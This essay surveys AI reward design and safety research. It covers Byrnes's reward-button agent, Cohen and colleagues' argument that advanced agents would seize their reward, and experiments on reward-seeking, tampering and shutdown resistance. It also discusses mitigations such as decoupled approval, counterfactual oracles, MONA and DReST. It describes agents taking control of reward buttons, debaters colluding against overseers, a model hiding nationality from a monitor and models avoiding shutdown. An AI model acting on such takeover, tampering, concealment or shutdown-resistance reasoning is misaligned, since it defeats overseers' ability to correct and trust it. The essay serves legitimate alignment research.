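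The operator connects the reward to a physical button on a wall and then goes through these steps:

1. Give the agent a good understanding of the world, for instance from videos, before it meets the button.
2. Turn off its other sources of reward, such as curiosity, or make them much weaker than the button.
3. Press the button a few times while the agent watches, so that it sees the press just before each reward.
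4. Promise a press for some task, and build up a record of keeping such promises.

Byrnes compares the presses to doses of an addictive drug. He thinks a few would be enough to make the agent want more, though telling it about the button would not, just as hearing about a drug doesn't make someone an addict. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, needed millions of rewards to play well, but a person who has eaten one excellent meal at a restaurant can plan how to book a table and get back there. The press is also easy to learn to want because it is a visible event that always comes right before the reward, whereas a wish to be helpful has no such event attached to it.

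One commenter objected that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, so the agent might come to resent the button. Byrnes replied that people have many other drives competing with the drug, and step 2 removes those. Byrnes added that if the agent started wanting other red buttons pressed, it would soon learn that pressing them brought no reward. This assumes that the agent keeps learning while it works, because a model that had finished training would never get that correction.

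Once the agent wants the button press, it will attempt any task that earns one, from writing an app to improving a solar cell. The operator doesn't have to supervise the work well, but must be able to tell afterwards whether it succeeded, and for some tasks they can't. For example, Byrnes considers asking the agent for a plan to make later AIs safe and pressing the button if the operator likes the plan. Experts disagree strongly about which safety plans would work, so the agent could earn the press with a plan that sounds good and fails. A second agent could argue against the plan, but Byrnes expects the two agents to cooperate to take control of the buttons, since both would gain from it.

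The larger failure comes when the agent can get button presses more easily by taking over than by working. Byrnes isn't sure what it would do then. It might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or connect more buttons to itself. He thinks it would probably want to remove most or all humans, because they could interfere.

### A year between the work and the press

Byrnes also describes a more careful offer. The operator gives the agent $100,000 and promises a press if the operator can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. They will wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing, and use the time to look for lawbreaking or other "funny business", which they define as they see fit. Ordinary lawyers and accountants can do most of the checking, and the year also gives the police and the public time to notice a problem.

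The wait before the reward makes fraud less attractive. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of reaching the target honestly and a 90% chance by fraud, and loses the press if anyone discovers the fraud. Fraud is then the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below 44%. If a week of checking would uncover 20% of such frauds, fraud gives the agent a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance of the press, against 50% for honest work. If a year would uncover 80%, the chance by fraud falls to 18%. Even with a year's wait, a fraud that takes two years to surface still earns the press. And because the operator decides what counts as funny business, the agent can gain by changing the operator's idea of it.

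The agent also has to care about a reward a year away. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per day, a button press in a year is worth 2.6% of a press today, and with 0.999 it is worth 69%. BoMAI would ignore the offer because the press would come after its episode had ended. So the delay works only on far-sighted agents, which also have the most to gain from long plans to seize the button.

During the year, the agent needs the operator to stay alive and to remain able and willing to press. Suppose the operator describes their symptoms to an agent that is waiting for its press, and they have an illness with a 30% chance of killing them if untreated. If the agent otherwise has a 90% chance of getting the press, falsely reassuring the operator lowers that to 63%. The agent therefore does better by sending them to hospital, whereas in the emergency example BoMAI, which was rewarded at every step,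 did better by keeping them in the room.

But the agent now cares about anything involving the operator that might affect whether the button is pressed. Suppose the operator plans to retire in six months and hand the button to a colleague, who the agent thinks would keep the promise with probability 0.5. Stopping the retirement is worth 0.4 of a press to the agent. It has a similar reason to keep the operator from reading an article that might change their mind. The agent has months to act on these incentives, and it is skilled enough to earn a billion dollars.

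A long wait also makes the promise less reliable. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) quoted by Byrnes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists reasons for an AI to doubt such a deal. The operator might change their mind, raise the standard, fail to recognise good work or become incapacitated. If those risks were 3%, 4%, 2% and 1% a year, the agent would have about a 90% chance of receiving its reward after one year, but only about 60% after five. Bostrom notes that the combined risk might exceed the risk of trying to seize control. A designer who lengthens the wait to catch more fraud therefore also lowers the expected value of honest work to the agent.

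### Why an advanced agent would intervene

Byrnes's operator deliberately teaches the agent to want the press. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent may come to want the same thing even when the operator intended something else. If the operator sends a large reward to show that they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

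In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind the argument:

1. **The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.** Cohen imagines an agent that plays each new video game 50 times before moving on to the next. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what earns reward.
2. **It plans rationally when it is uncertain.** It runs a test if the answer is worth more than the test costs. Cohen has designed an agent for which this fails, but he expects ordinary progress to produce agents for which it holds.
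3. **It takes seriously the idea that reward is the signal itself.** Unlike a chess program, an agent that already has to understand computers and cameras can add this idea at little cost.
4. **Testing the idea is cheap.** This fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because the test takes up too much of the time it cares about.
5. **Some plan available to the agent would give it control of its reward.** Cohen thinks this is probably true if the agent has a wide enough range of actions.
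6. **It can beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.** The opponents would be the people trying to keep control.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs the test and finds that its reward follows the signal. The last two make it able to act on this finding.

The podcast's host asked why such an agent wouldn't quietly alter its own code and leave everyone alone. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, which would end its reward. The agent would also keep reducing the risk of losing its reward whenever it could, even from one in a million to one in ten million, perhaps by building a defence against comets. This would use energy that people need to grow food.

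Using other AIs as guards doesn't reassure him. If the guards also want reward, the most advanced agent can offer to secure everyone's reward permanently, and the guards have no reason to refuse. Byrnes has a similar worry about the two debaters.

The conclusion depends on every assumption, so a designer can avoid it by making just one of them false. BoMAI's short horizon is aimed at the fourth assumption, and its sealed room at the fifth. Byrnes's delayed offer makes both more likely to hold, because an agent that is waiting a year for a button press has plenty of time for experiments and a bank account to pay for them.

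### Do trained agents want reward?

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against this picture, using the example of a trash-collecting robot that has no interest in the button. Byrnes thinks he and Turner are both right, because Turner denies that every agent will inevitably want the button pressed, while Byrnes claims only that an operator who follows the steps can produce an agent that wants this.

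What an agent learns to want depends largely on what it perceives just before the reward. Byrnes describes a version that hides the button from the agent. The agent sends an email, and its operators pause it, read the email, choose a score and restart it with the reward. To the agent, the reward seems to come from sending the email, so it may learn to like writing good emails.

He still expects this to go badly, because the operators can reward only what they can see. He calls such rewards "behaviorist", a term he defines in *Reward Function Design*. An agent trained on them might learn to value seeming to complete the task, and to see getting caught, rather than cheating, as bad. It could then try to send out a copy of itself to gain money and power, even if it had no interest in a reward button.

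Cohen's reply to Turner starts with an agent that keeps encountering new video games. To succeed, it has to treat the score as evidence about what it should be doing, and Cohen thinks this amounts to pursuing reward. He also doubts that anything could collect reward far better than every human without trying to. This is a good argument about agents that have to discover their goals as they go, but it gives less reason to think they would tamper with the score. Someone can spend an afternoon chasing a high score without thinking of rewiring the machine, so Cohen needs his third assumption to get from pursuing reward to tampering with it.

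*When is reward ever the optimization target* makes a different objection to Turner. Evolution doesn't plan, but it produced people who plan explicitly to win at Go. Similarly, a training method that doesn't plan for reward may still produce systems that do. The argument shows only that reward-seeking systems are possible, so the rest of the dispute depends on evidence.

In 2026, OpenAI's alignment blog reported that versions of several frontier models saved during training reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted, without special prompting. The blog calls such reasoning a poor measure of reward-seeking, since a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

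*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used invented documents to give models from the family of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, one of two sets of beliefs. In one, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. The models then did a coding task that tested whether they would keep a promise. A version from late in reinforcement learning broke its promise far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task.

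Both stories contained one party that wanted honesty and one that wanted results, so the model wasn't just reacting to a mention of either. It gave particular weight to the grader, which is hard to explain if training had left only habits that don't depend on where reward comes from. But breaking a promise to please a grader is very different from seizing the grader's computer, and the experiment doesn't test whether the model would do the latter.

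A visible reward may make things worse, as Byrnes would predict. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) find that reinforcement learning can make a model chase a displayed payoff, such as a balance or a score. The model did this in areas outside its training and sacrificed the real task to do it. An operator who shows the agent a video feed of the button or a running total might be teaching it to care about the display.

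None of this establishes why a model would want reward. It might want a high score for its own sake, or because a high-scoring model avoids being changed and gains influence later. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers both. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by the researchers who ran the belief experiment, says the case for expecting reward-seeking models to be harder to correct is strongest for those that please their overseers now to achieve something else later. The difference also matters to anyone who hopes to reward a model in exchange for good behavior, because a score can satisfy only a model that wants it for its own sake.

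### Paying for good conduct

Byrnes's operator keeps the agent wanting more and rewards it only for results. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite. If an AI wants something that is cheap to provide, its developers should give the AI almost all of it for not misbehaving and hold back only a little to reward good work.

The proposal compares such wants to hunger. A good person can be hungry, but almost anyone will steal if that is the only way to eat. An AI that wants a high score is in a similar position when it can get one only by cheating, but the developers can easily type one in.

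In the example, the AI wants its developers to calculate a training update using a reward of 1, and it doesn't care whether they ever apply the update to the model in use. The developers give this reward at the end of each task, as long as they haven't caught the AI undermining their control, and they add a small bonus for doing the task well.

To find out how much to pay, the developers offer the AI a choice:

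- a guaranteed payment, plus an optional bonus for good work
- a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome that it would get if they caught it misbehaving.

The developers adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the first option, which stands for cooperating, and the second, which stands for trying to take what it wants. They repeat the test on other kinds of task. They have to honour whatever the AI chooses, or it will learn not to believe them.

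A reward set this way also reduces the gain from flattery. The doubtful operator in the earlier example rates a true diagnosis 0.5 and a false reassurance 0.8. If the rating is the whole reward and a caught lie earns nothing, lying earns more on average when the chance of being caught is below 37.5%. If the agent instead gets 0.95 for any session in which nobody catches it lying, plus 0.05 times the rating, the truth earns 0.975 and an uncaught lie earns 0.99. Lying then earns more on average only if the chance of being caught is below about 1.5%. The operator doesn't have to grade answers accurately for this to work, though someone still has to catch some lies.

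The same arithmetic explains the main worry, which is that payment would make an AI less useful. With the rating alone, an answer rated 1 earns 0.8 more than an answer rated 0.2. With the fixed payment, it earns only 0.04 more, so the agent might stop trying after its code fails a few tests. People who commented on drafts of the proposal disagreed about this more than anything else. Some couldn't see why payment would have this effect, and others were nearly certain that it would.

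Developers might restore the AI's effort by training it further to do its tasks well while keeping the payments in place, which one could call payment-augmented reinforcement learning. But the AI might then get used to the payments and stop being satisfied by them, as people do with a pay rise. An AI may have to care a good deal about the bonus to work hard for it, and then the fixed payment no longer satisfies most of what it wants.

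Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* makes a related proposal. It suggests using training to prepare the model for later reward by giving it a separate desire for a high score on the current task. If faulty rewards then encourage cheating, training should strengthen this desire rather than something more dangerous, and developers can satisfy it when the model is deployed. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports early results in which this approach reduced cheating in deployment, even when training had reinforced cheating.

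### When the agent prefers the paying operator

Let w be the value to the agent of what the operator pays, and q the probability it assigns to receiving it. Let v be the value of a captured button, and s its estimate of the chance that a capture would succeed. If failure and non-payment are both worth 0, the agent prefers the paying operator when

q × w > s × v

For the Redwood payment, w is 0.99 of v, so an agent that is 95% sure of being paid tries to take over only if it puts its chance of success above about 94%. This threshold is the same whatever the neutral outcome is worth, as long as failure and non-payment both lead to it, because the same amount drops out of both sides of the comparison.

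The value of w relative to v depends on what the agent wants. These examples assume that it is certain of payment.

| What the agent wants | The operator's offer | What a capture would bring | It attempts a capture if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full score on this task and nothing more | 99% of that | All of it | 99% |
| As many presses as possible | One a year | One a second | About 1 in 32 million |
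| As many resources as possible | 1% of the universe | All of it | 1% |

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a case like the last row, in which an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, doesn't mind risk, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To keep it from rebelling, people would have to offer it more than half of everything. The second row is a problem for Byrnes's button, because if each press makes the agent want another, people can't realistically press the button often enough to compete with a machine that presses it every second.

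Bostrom's solution was to build an AI that would get less satisfaction from each successive reward. Its reward tokens would be secret number sequences, the first giving it 99% of the most satisfaction it could ever have, the second 99% of what remained, and so on. Suppose cooperation carries a 1% risk of losing each token, and rebellion a 2% risk of losing the next one. Cooperating is then worth 0.99 of the maximum, while rebelling is worth at most about 0.98, even if it secures every later token. Byrnes points out that nobody now expects to be able to just give an AI a goal like this. The Redwood proposal instead looks for AIs that already have wants that take little to satisfy, but it depends on finding out what those wants are.

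The one attempt it reports shows how hard this is. The test offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good answer to a history question, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. Claude reluctantly took the donation in one conversation and declined to choose in the other. It generally denied having hidden preferences, which could be true or could be what an AI would say if it thought its developers disapproved of them.

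Rewarding an AI with a high score also leaves wants that are harder to satisfy. If 90% of its unwanted motivation is for a high score and 10% is for power, giving it the score leaves power as the main thing it still wants. The AI would remain cautious, because it would lose the rewards if it were caught seeking power, but according to the proposal, it may be safer in some cases not to offer the rewards. A high score can't satisfy an AI that wants it only as a means to power.

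The agent estimates s itself and may be wrong. An AI that overrates its abilities might attempt a takeover that is unlikely to work. The choice test can't rule this out, because a stated 99% chance in a lottery may not affect an AI in the same way as its own confidence in a plan. As AIs become more capable, s also rises because a takeover is more likely to succeed. According to the proposal, payment is unlikely to restrain a vastly superhuman AI that isn't otherwise on our side.

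That leaves q, the agent's trust in the operator. Developers can raise it by giving the rewards they promise, including during tests, but the AI has to believe that they did. It knows that its developers can influence its beliefs, so its record of past rewards might be false. In the experiment with models related to o3, researchers changed what a model believed about its own grader by training it on made-up documents, which gives an AI grounds for this suspicion.

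## Ways to arrange reward, departure and review

Reward restrains an agent only if the agent trusts the operator to give it. A designer can also reduce what the agent stands to gain from influencing the operator by changing who rates what, when they rate it and what happens if someone leaves. One such change is to give a single reward at the end of the session, but this still leaves the agent with a reason to win the operator over. Other designs remove other incentives, and each has drawbacks.

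### A fixed session with a neutral departure payoff

The most direct way to stop an agent from prolonging a session is to calculate every session's return over the same number of steps. The operator still grades each answer and may leave at any time. If they leave early, the computer fills in each missing step with a credit the designer chose before the session began, such as the average grade that earlier operators gave for similar questions. If the credit depended on anything in the session, the agent could raise it, for instance by making its next answers sound promising just as the operator gets up to leave.

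The credit has to be surprisingly accurate. Let d be the credit for each missing step. In the emergency example, where 19 steps are missing, d has to be above about 0.684 for the truth to pay more than the lie. Now suppose a healthy operator asks the same question. An honest "no" earns 14 over the whole session. A false alarm earns, say, 0.2 before the operator rushes off, so honesty pays more if

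0.2 + 19d < 14

and d has to be below about 0.726. In a session of 100 steps, the acceptable range shrinks to between 0.697 and 0.705. An average over past operators will often miss it, because operators differ. If this operator usually enters 0.6, a credit of 0.7 makes the false alarm worth 13.5 and the honest answer only 12.

If the credit is much too high, the agent will want to stop immediately, as it would if all its rewards were negative. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful.

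The designer could avoid estimating the credit by having a colleague take over when an operator leaves. The agent then keeps earning real grades, as Knox and Stone's robot did when it reappeared at the start of the maze. But the agent now gains by replacing a strict operator with a lenient one. In BoMAI's room, the colleague would have to be inside already, because the episode must end before the door opens.

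Fixing the session's length also changes the effect of discounting. If the agent gets a single reward at the end, then according to *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), discounting doesn't affect which policy is best, because it shrinks every possible reward by the same factor. But if success ends the session early, discounting favours policies that succeed sooner. A designer who wants a prompt diagnosis therefore has to give the reward when the agent makes the diagnosis.

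These arrangements don't change how the operator judges an answer, so an agent still gains by flattering the operator, even in a perfectly neutral session.

### Rating actions the agent didn't take

One way to make some kinds of influence worthless is to ask the operator about a different action from the one the agent carried out. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from a slower version of this idea, in which the agent proposes an action, a supervisor rates it, and only then does the agent act. Because the rating comes first, it is honest even if the action would corrupt the ratings.

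A supervisor can't review every step of a fast agent in advance. In decoupled approval, the agent therefore picks two actions independently, using the same policy for both. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. The rating changes only how likely the agent is to choose the rated action in future. The supervisor can give the rating later because the agent doesn't wait for it before acting.

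Suppose an agent can collect an apple, which deserves a rating of 1, or push a block, which deserves a 0 but adds 10 to the next rating.

| What the agent does | Recorded rating for "collect the apple" | Recorded rating for "push the block" |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the apple | 1 | 0 |
| Pushes the block | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary agent gets a rating only for what it did, so it compares 1 for the apple with 10 for the block and learns to push the block. Under decoupled approval, the agent's own action decides which row applies, and the apple's rating is 1 higher in both rows. Uesato and colleagues prove that if tampering adds the same amount to every rating, it does not change the average direction of learning in one of their two algorithms. They also prove that the other algorithm eventually ranks the actions as the supervisor does.

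The supervisor rates how good an action is overall, including its later consequences. The agent can therefore maximise only the next rating, using a discount factor of 0, which removes its incentive to keep the operator present. In the emergency question, the truth earns 1 and the lie earns 0.7, and later ratings don't count.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an avatar collects apples. The world stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the avatar can push. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

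| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the avatar can't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows show results for a policy gradient method. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. An agent with nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks still did so in 6% of episodes, so the best result suggests that the remaining disturbances were accidental.

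Making the agent short-sighted prevented most of the tampering. A short-sighted agent rated on the action it took no longer went looking for blocks, but it still threw one if it happened to pass by. Decoupling prevented most of the remaining cases. The detector had reliably caught an earlier agent, but the new agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

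The experiment used a trained network as the supervisor, so it doesn't show that people could give such ratings. People would find this harder than ordinary grading, because they'd have to imagine the results of an action the agent never took. The agents also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than any person could rate.

The guarantee fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own rating. This severely limits the method in conversation. If the agent puts the operator in a good mood, every rating rises by a similar amount and the agent gains nothing. But a persuasive argument for a wrong answer mainly raises the rating of that answer. The operator also has to read an answer to rate it, so the answer can influence them even if the agent never officially gives it. Decoupling suits a robot better than an adviser, because the operator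 can rate a description of pushing a block without the block being moved.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

An agent can't gain by persuading a reader if it receives reward only when no one reads its output. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this principle to design a question-answering system, or oracle. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle wants to escape and some message would persuade people to let it out.

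Their counterfactual oracle writes its answer, and then a random event decides what happens. Usually the system shuts down with a reward of 0, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally the computer hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer against it. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a scoring rule that gives the best expected score to an honest estimate. A common choice is S = −(F − o)².

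Suppose F is 1 if the person asking has a stroke this week and 0 otherwise, and the chance of a stroke is 30% if nobody warns them. An answer of 0.3 has an expected score of −0.21, while a reassuring 0 has an expected score of −0.30. The oracle can't tell in advance whether people will see its answer, so it gives 0.3 every time. It gains nothing by keeping the operator present, because it has already shut down by the time the operator reads the answer.

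The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its prediction, which is what a patient needs to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask about risks want predictions they can then prevent from coming true. A system rewarded for being right after people react would have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling predictions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw a prediction, the company earned its natural profit. When people saw it, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would naturally earn 6 therefore earns 7.8 if people see the network predict 6. As intended, the network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones. A network rewarded for public accuracy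 would do best to predict 10.5 for the same company, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

The design removes the human from the rating, so it works only for questions that a machine can score, which rules out requests such as writing a good essay. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

Erasure also leaves some people without an answer: one patient in a hundred, if it happens 1% of the time. The operator can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first might then predict a world in which people act on the second one's answer. And since the oracle learns only from erasures, it would need about 100,000 questions to get a thousand lessons. The 2021 paper describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Everyone then gets an answer,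 but the designers need a system whose planning they can edit in this way.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but allows the oracle to choose only from a short list, such as "yes" and "no" for the emergency question. This is a stricter form of Wei Dai's suggestion to limit the number and length of answers, and it leaves little chance that an answer will hypnotize readers or change their outlook on life. The oracle must pursue only its reward for the current answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that are each harmless. An answer can still cause the outcome that earns its reward, as when a tip to buy a stock raises the price. The design also doesn't suit questions that need long answers, such as a request for a proof.

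### Scoring what the operator learned

In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen describes his first idea for BoMAI, in which the operator still reads the agent's answer but the reward depends on a test instead of the operator's opinion. The operator asks a question, reads the answer and then receives a randomly chosen prediction task, such as predicting whether a certain compound will suppress a certain protein. They make their prediction before leaving the room. Later, somebody checks the prediction against the outside world, and the score becomes the agent's reward.

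A false reassurance now earns the agent little, however good it sounds, because it leads the operator to predict badly. Suppose the task is to predict whether a hospital would find a stroke. An operator who doubted the true diagnosis and liked the false one would have rated the lie higher, but the agent now earns more by convincing them of the truth. It still gains from influencing what they believe, as any teacher does. It has a reason to keep them talking only while further teaching would improve the prediction, and a reason to end the conversation if more discussion would confuse them.

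The reward depends on events after the door opens, which would normally give the agent an incentive to influence the outside world. To prevent this, Cohen restricts the agent to models that predict the recorded outcome without access to the agent's answer. The agent therefore can't represent a plan to change the outcome by what it says.

The restriction makes the agent's models wrong whenever its answer affects the outcome. If the operator takes a treatment because of the answer, and the treatment prevents the stroke, the agent can't predict this. The prediction tasks therefore need to be about things the operator won't change by acting on the answer.

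Scoring the predictions well is also hard. Cohen expected that with an obvious scoring rule, the agent would tell the operator to predict failure for everything, since most things don't work. Suppose 5% of compounds work, and the score is 1 minus the squared error. An operator who always gives a 5% chance scores about 0.95 on average, so knowing more can raise the score by only about 0.05. If the designers choose the tasks so that half the compounds work, an operator who always says 50% scores 0.75, and the agent can gain about five times as much by teaching the operator.

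An agent rewarded for improving predictions in general might not answer the operator's question. Cohen imagined asking it about cancer and being told that the operator had bigger gaps in their knowledge of economics. Matching the tasks to the question would help. He proposed all this from memory and said he had little confidence that it would work. Unlike the other designs here, this one has not been tested in an experiment.

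### Far-sighted ratings for a short-sighted agent

An operator who can judge where a plan is heading doesn't need to wait for the outcome. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use this to separate planning from reward. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent maximises

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It gives no weight to rewards at later steps. Any foresight in its behaviour therefore has to come from plans that the overseer also thinks are good.

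This arrangement resembles the TAMER robot, which maximised the next human reward, and has the same advantage. In the emergency, an agent that says yes gets its rating for that answer and loses nothing when the operator leaves. Because each step is judged by its own rating, the agent also has no reason to spend three dull steps winning the operator over to get higher ratings later.

Farquhar and colleagues prove this with the causal diagrams introduced earlier. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only on its current situation and rewards. Those rewards include the overseer's approval, so the agent can still gain by making a bad action look promising.

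They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards at the same steps.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which made the coding step easy. Its recorded reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. Training with MONA led to lower recorded reward but better programs.

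In the second setting, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The experimenters rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities and kept everything else the same, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's performance stayed the same and was about the best possible without using nationality.

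The third setting is closest to the retention incentive. An agent in a small grid earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. If the agent leaves one box in front of the camera, the episode continues and it can push in both boxes. It loses only 0.01 per step, so the extra reward easily outweighs the penalty for taking longer. An agent that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera, while the fully short-sighted one pushed in a single box and let the episode end.

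The overseer's foresight didn't have to be perfect. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to it in the grid, the agent had to plan a few steps ahead itself to finish the task, but they could still choose a horizon at which the agent worked well without blocking the camera.

The approval has to be a prediction, made before the outcome is known. In one version of the loan task, the experimenters let a frozen copy of the model finish the job and used the result as the approval for the summary. The trained model soon learned to hide nationality in the summary for the copy to find. In the same way, a company would bring back the retention incentive if it rated a chatbot's replies by whether the user was still there ten minutes later, even if the chatbot cared only about its next rating. Telling human overseers that long conversations are a good sign would also bring it back.

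MONA doesn't stop an agent from earning reward through a single bad action. The programming model could still earn a full score in its second step by writing code that checked for the expected tests and printed the expected results. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent flattery within one reply either. The therapy chatbots that were trained on one rating per conversation and learned to encourage drug use would probably have learned it under MONA too.

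MONA's drawback is that the agent won't discover good plans that its overseer can't recognise. When AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat a champion in 2016, one of its best moves looked like a blunder to experts at the time, so an overseer would have rated it badly. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was unnecessary for the systems of the day and recommended better monitoring first. They expect that to change once agents can learn to evade monitoring, as the loan model did on a small scale.

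### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

MONA removes the agent's interest in later steps. Another approach lets the agent plan through the whole session but trains it to have no preference about when the session ends. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) presents a reward function for this called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is the whole course of an episode.

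The agent goes through the same situation many times. Each time, it earns less for choosing an episode length that it has already chosen often. In the i-th run, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in an episode of this length, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by m means that a perfect short episode is worth as much as a perfect long one. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the short episode ten times in a row earns 0.59 of the normal reward for choosing it again, and 1.69 times the normal reward for switching.

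The trainers also keep the agent from remembering its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible within that length.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained larger agents in this way. In one small grid, the agent normally has time to reach a coin worth 2. If it presses a button that delays shutdown, it can reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button. A perfect DReST agent presses it half the time and takes the best coin it can reach in each case.

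In new grids, DReST agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, while ordinary agents scored 0. Neutrality measures how random an agent's choice of length is, and reaches 1 when the agent chooses evenly between two lengths. DReST agents scored 0.74 for usefulness, the share of the available coins they collected given the length they had chosen, while ordinary agents scored 0.67 and 0.64 under the two training methods. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

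A newer write-up, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The more important test offered each model an option it hadn't met in training, which made shutdown more likely to come later. Choosing this option always raised the model's expected score but lowered its score for any given episode length.

| Model | Average chance of paying, before training | After training | Questions on which paying was its likeliest choice, before | After |
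|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

The training seems to have taught something more specific than randomness, since a model that had only become more random would have moved toward 50%. When the experimenters changed the scoring so that influencing shutdown improved the score at every length, Qwen sensibly favoured it. Llama had learned a cruder rule and still avoided it.

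In an earlier test, a smaller model could run for longer by influencing a human overseer, and it did so 91% of the time with ordinary training and 47% with DReST. Since there were two options, 47% is close to chance, which makes it weaker evidence that the model had lost its preference for running longer.

### Does a neutral agent tell the truth?

An agent with no preference about session length may still lie in the emergency. If answering yes always makes the operator leave and answering no always makes them stay, the two answers lead to sessions of different lengths. An agent with no preference between those lengths gives the false answer half the time.

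In practice, an operator might stay after a yes or leave after a no. According to the theory behind DReST, an agent trained with it should then act as if it can't change the chance of each session length. It compares the answers separately for each length.

| | Operator leaves after step 1 | Operator stays for all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 1 | 14.3 |
| False answer | 0.7 | 14 |

The truth scores higher in both columns, so the agent tells the truth even if a yes makes departure far more likely. But if the operator rates the true diagnosis 0.5 and the false one 0.8, the same comparison favours the lie, so DReST does not remove the incentive to manipulate the operator's judgement.

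Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions developed for shutdown impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse. Cullen and colleagues, however, report that their grid agents need little extra training and score higher for usefulness. Both can be right, because the usefulness score doesn't count what the agent loses by stopping early. In the grid with two coins, the ordinary agent collects 4 every time, while the perfect DReST agent collects 3 on average and still scores 1 for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't the everyday meaning of "usefulness", but they expect the difference to matter less in settings where the agent can't simply choose how long an episode lasts.

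How large a tax is worth accepting also depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist an ending. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An explicit request to comply reduced this to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in the three models they tested. Thorstad therefore hesitates to treat the experiment as strong evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. He compares the problem to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. An agent might similarly prefer to continue but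 stop on request.

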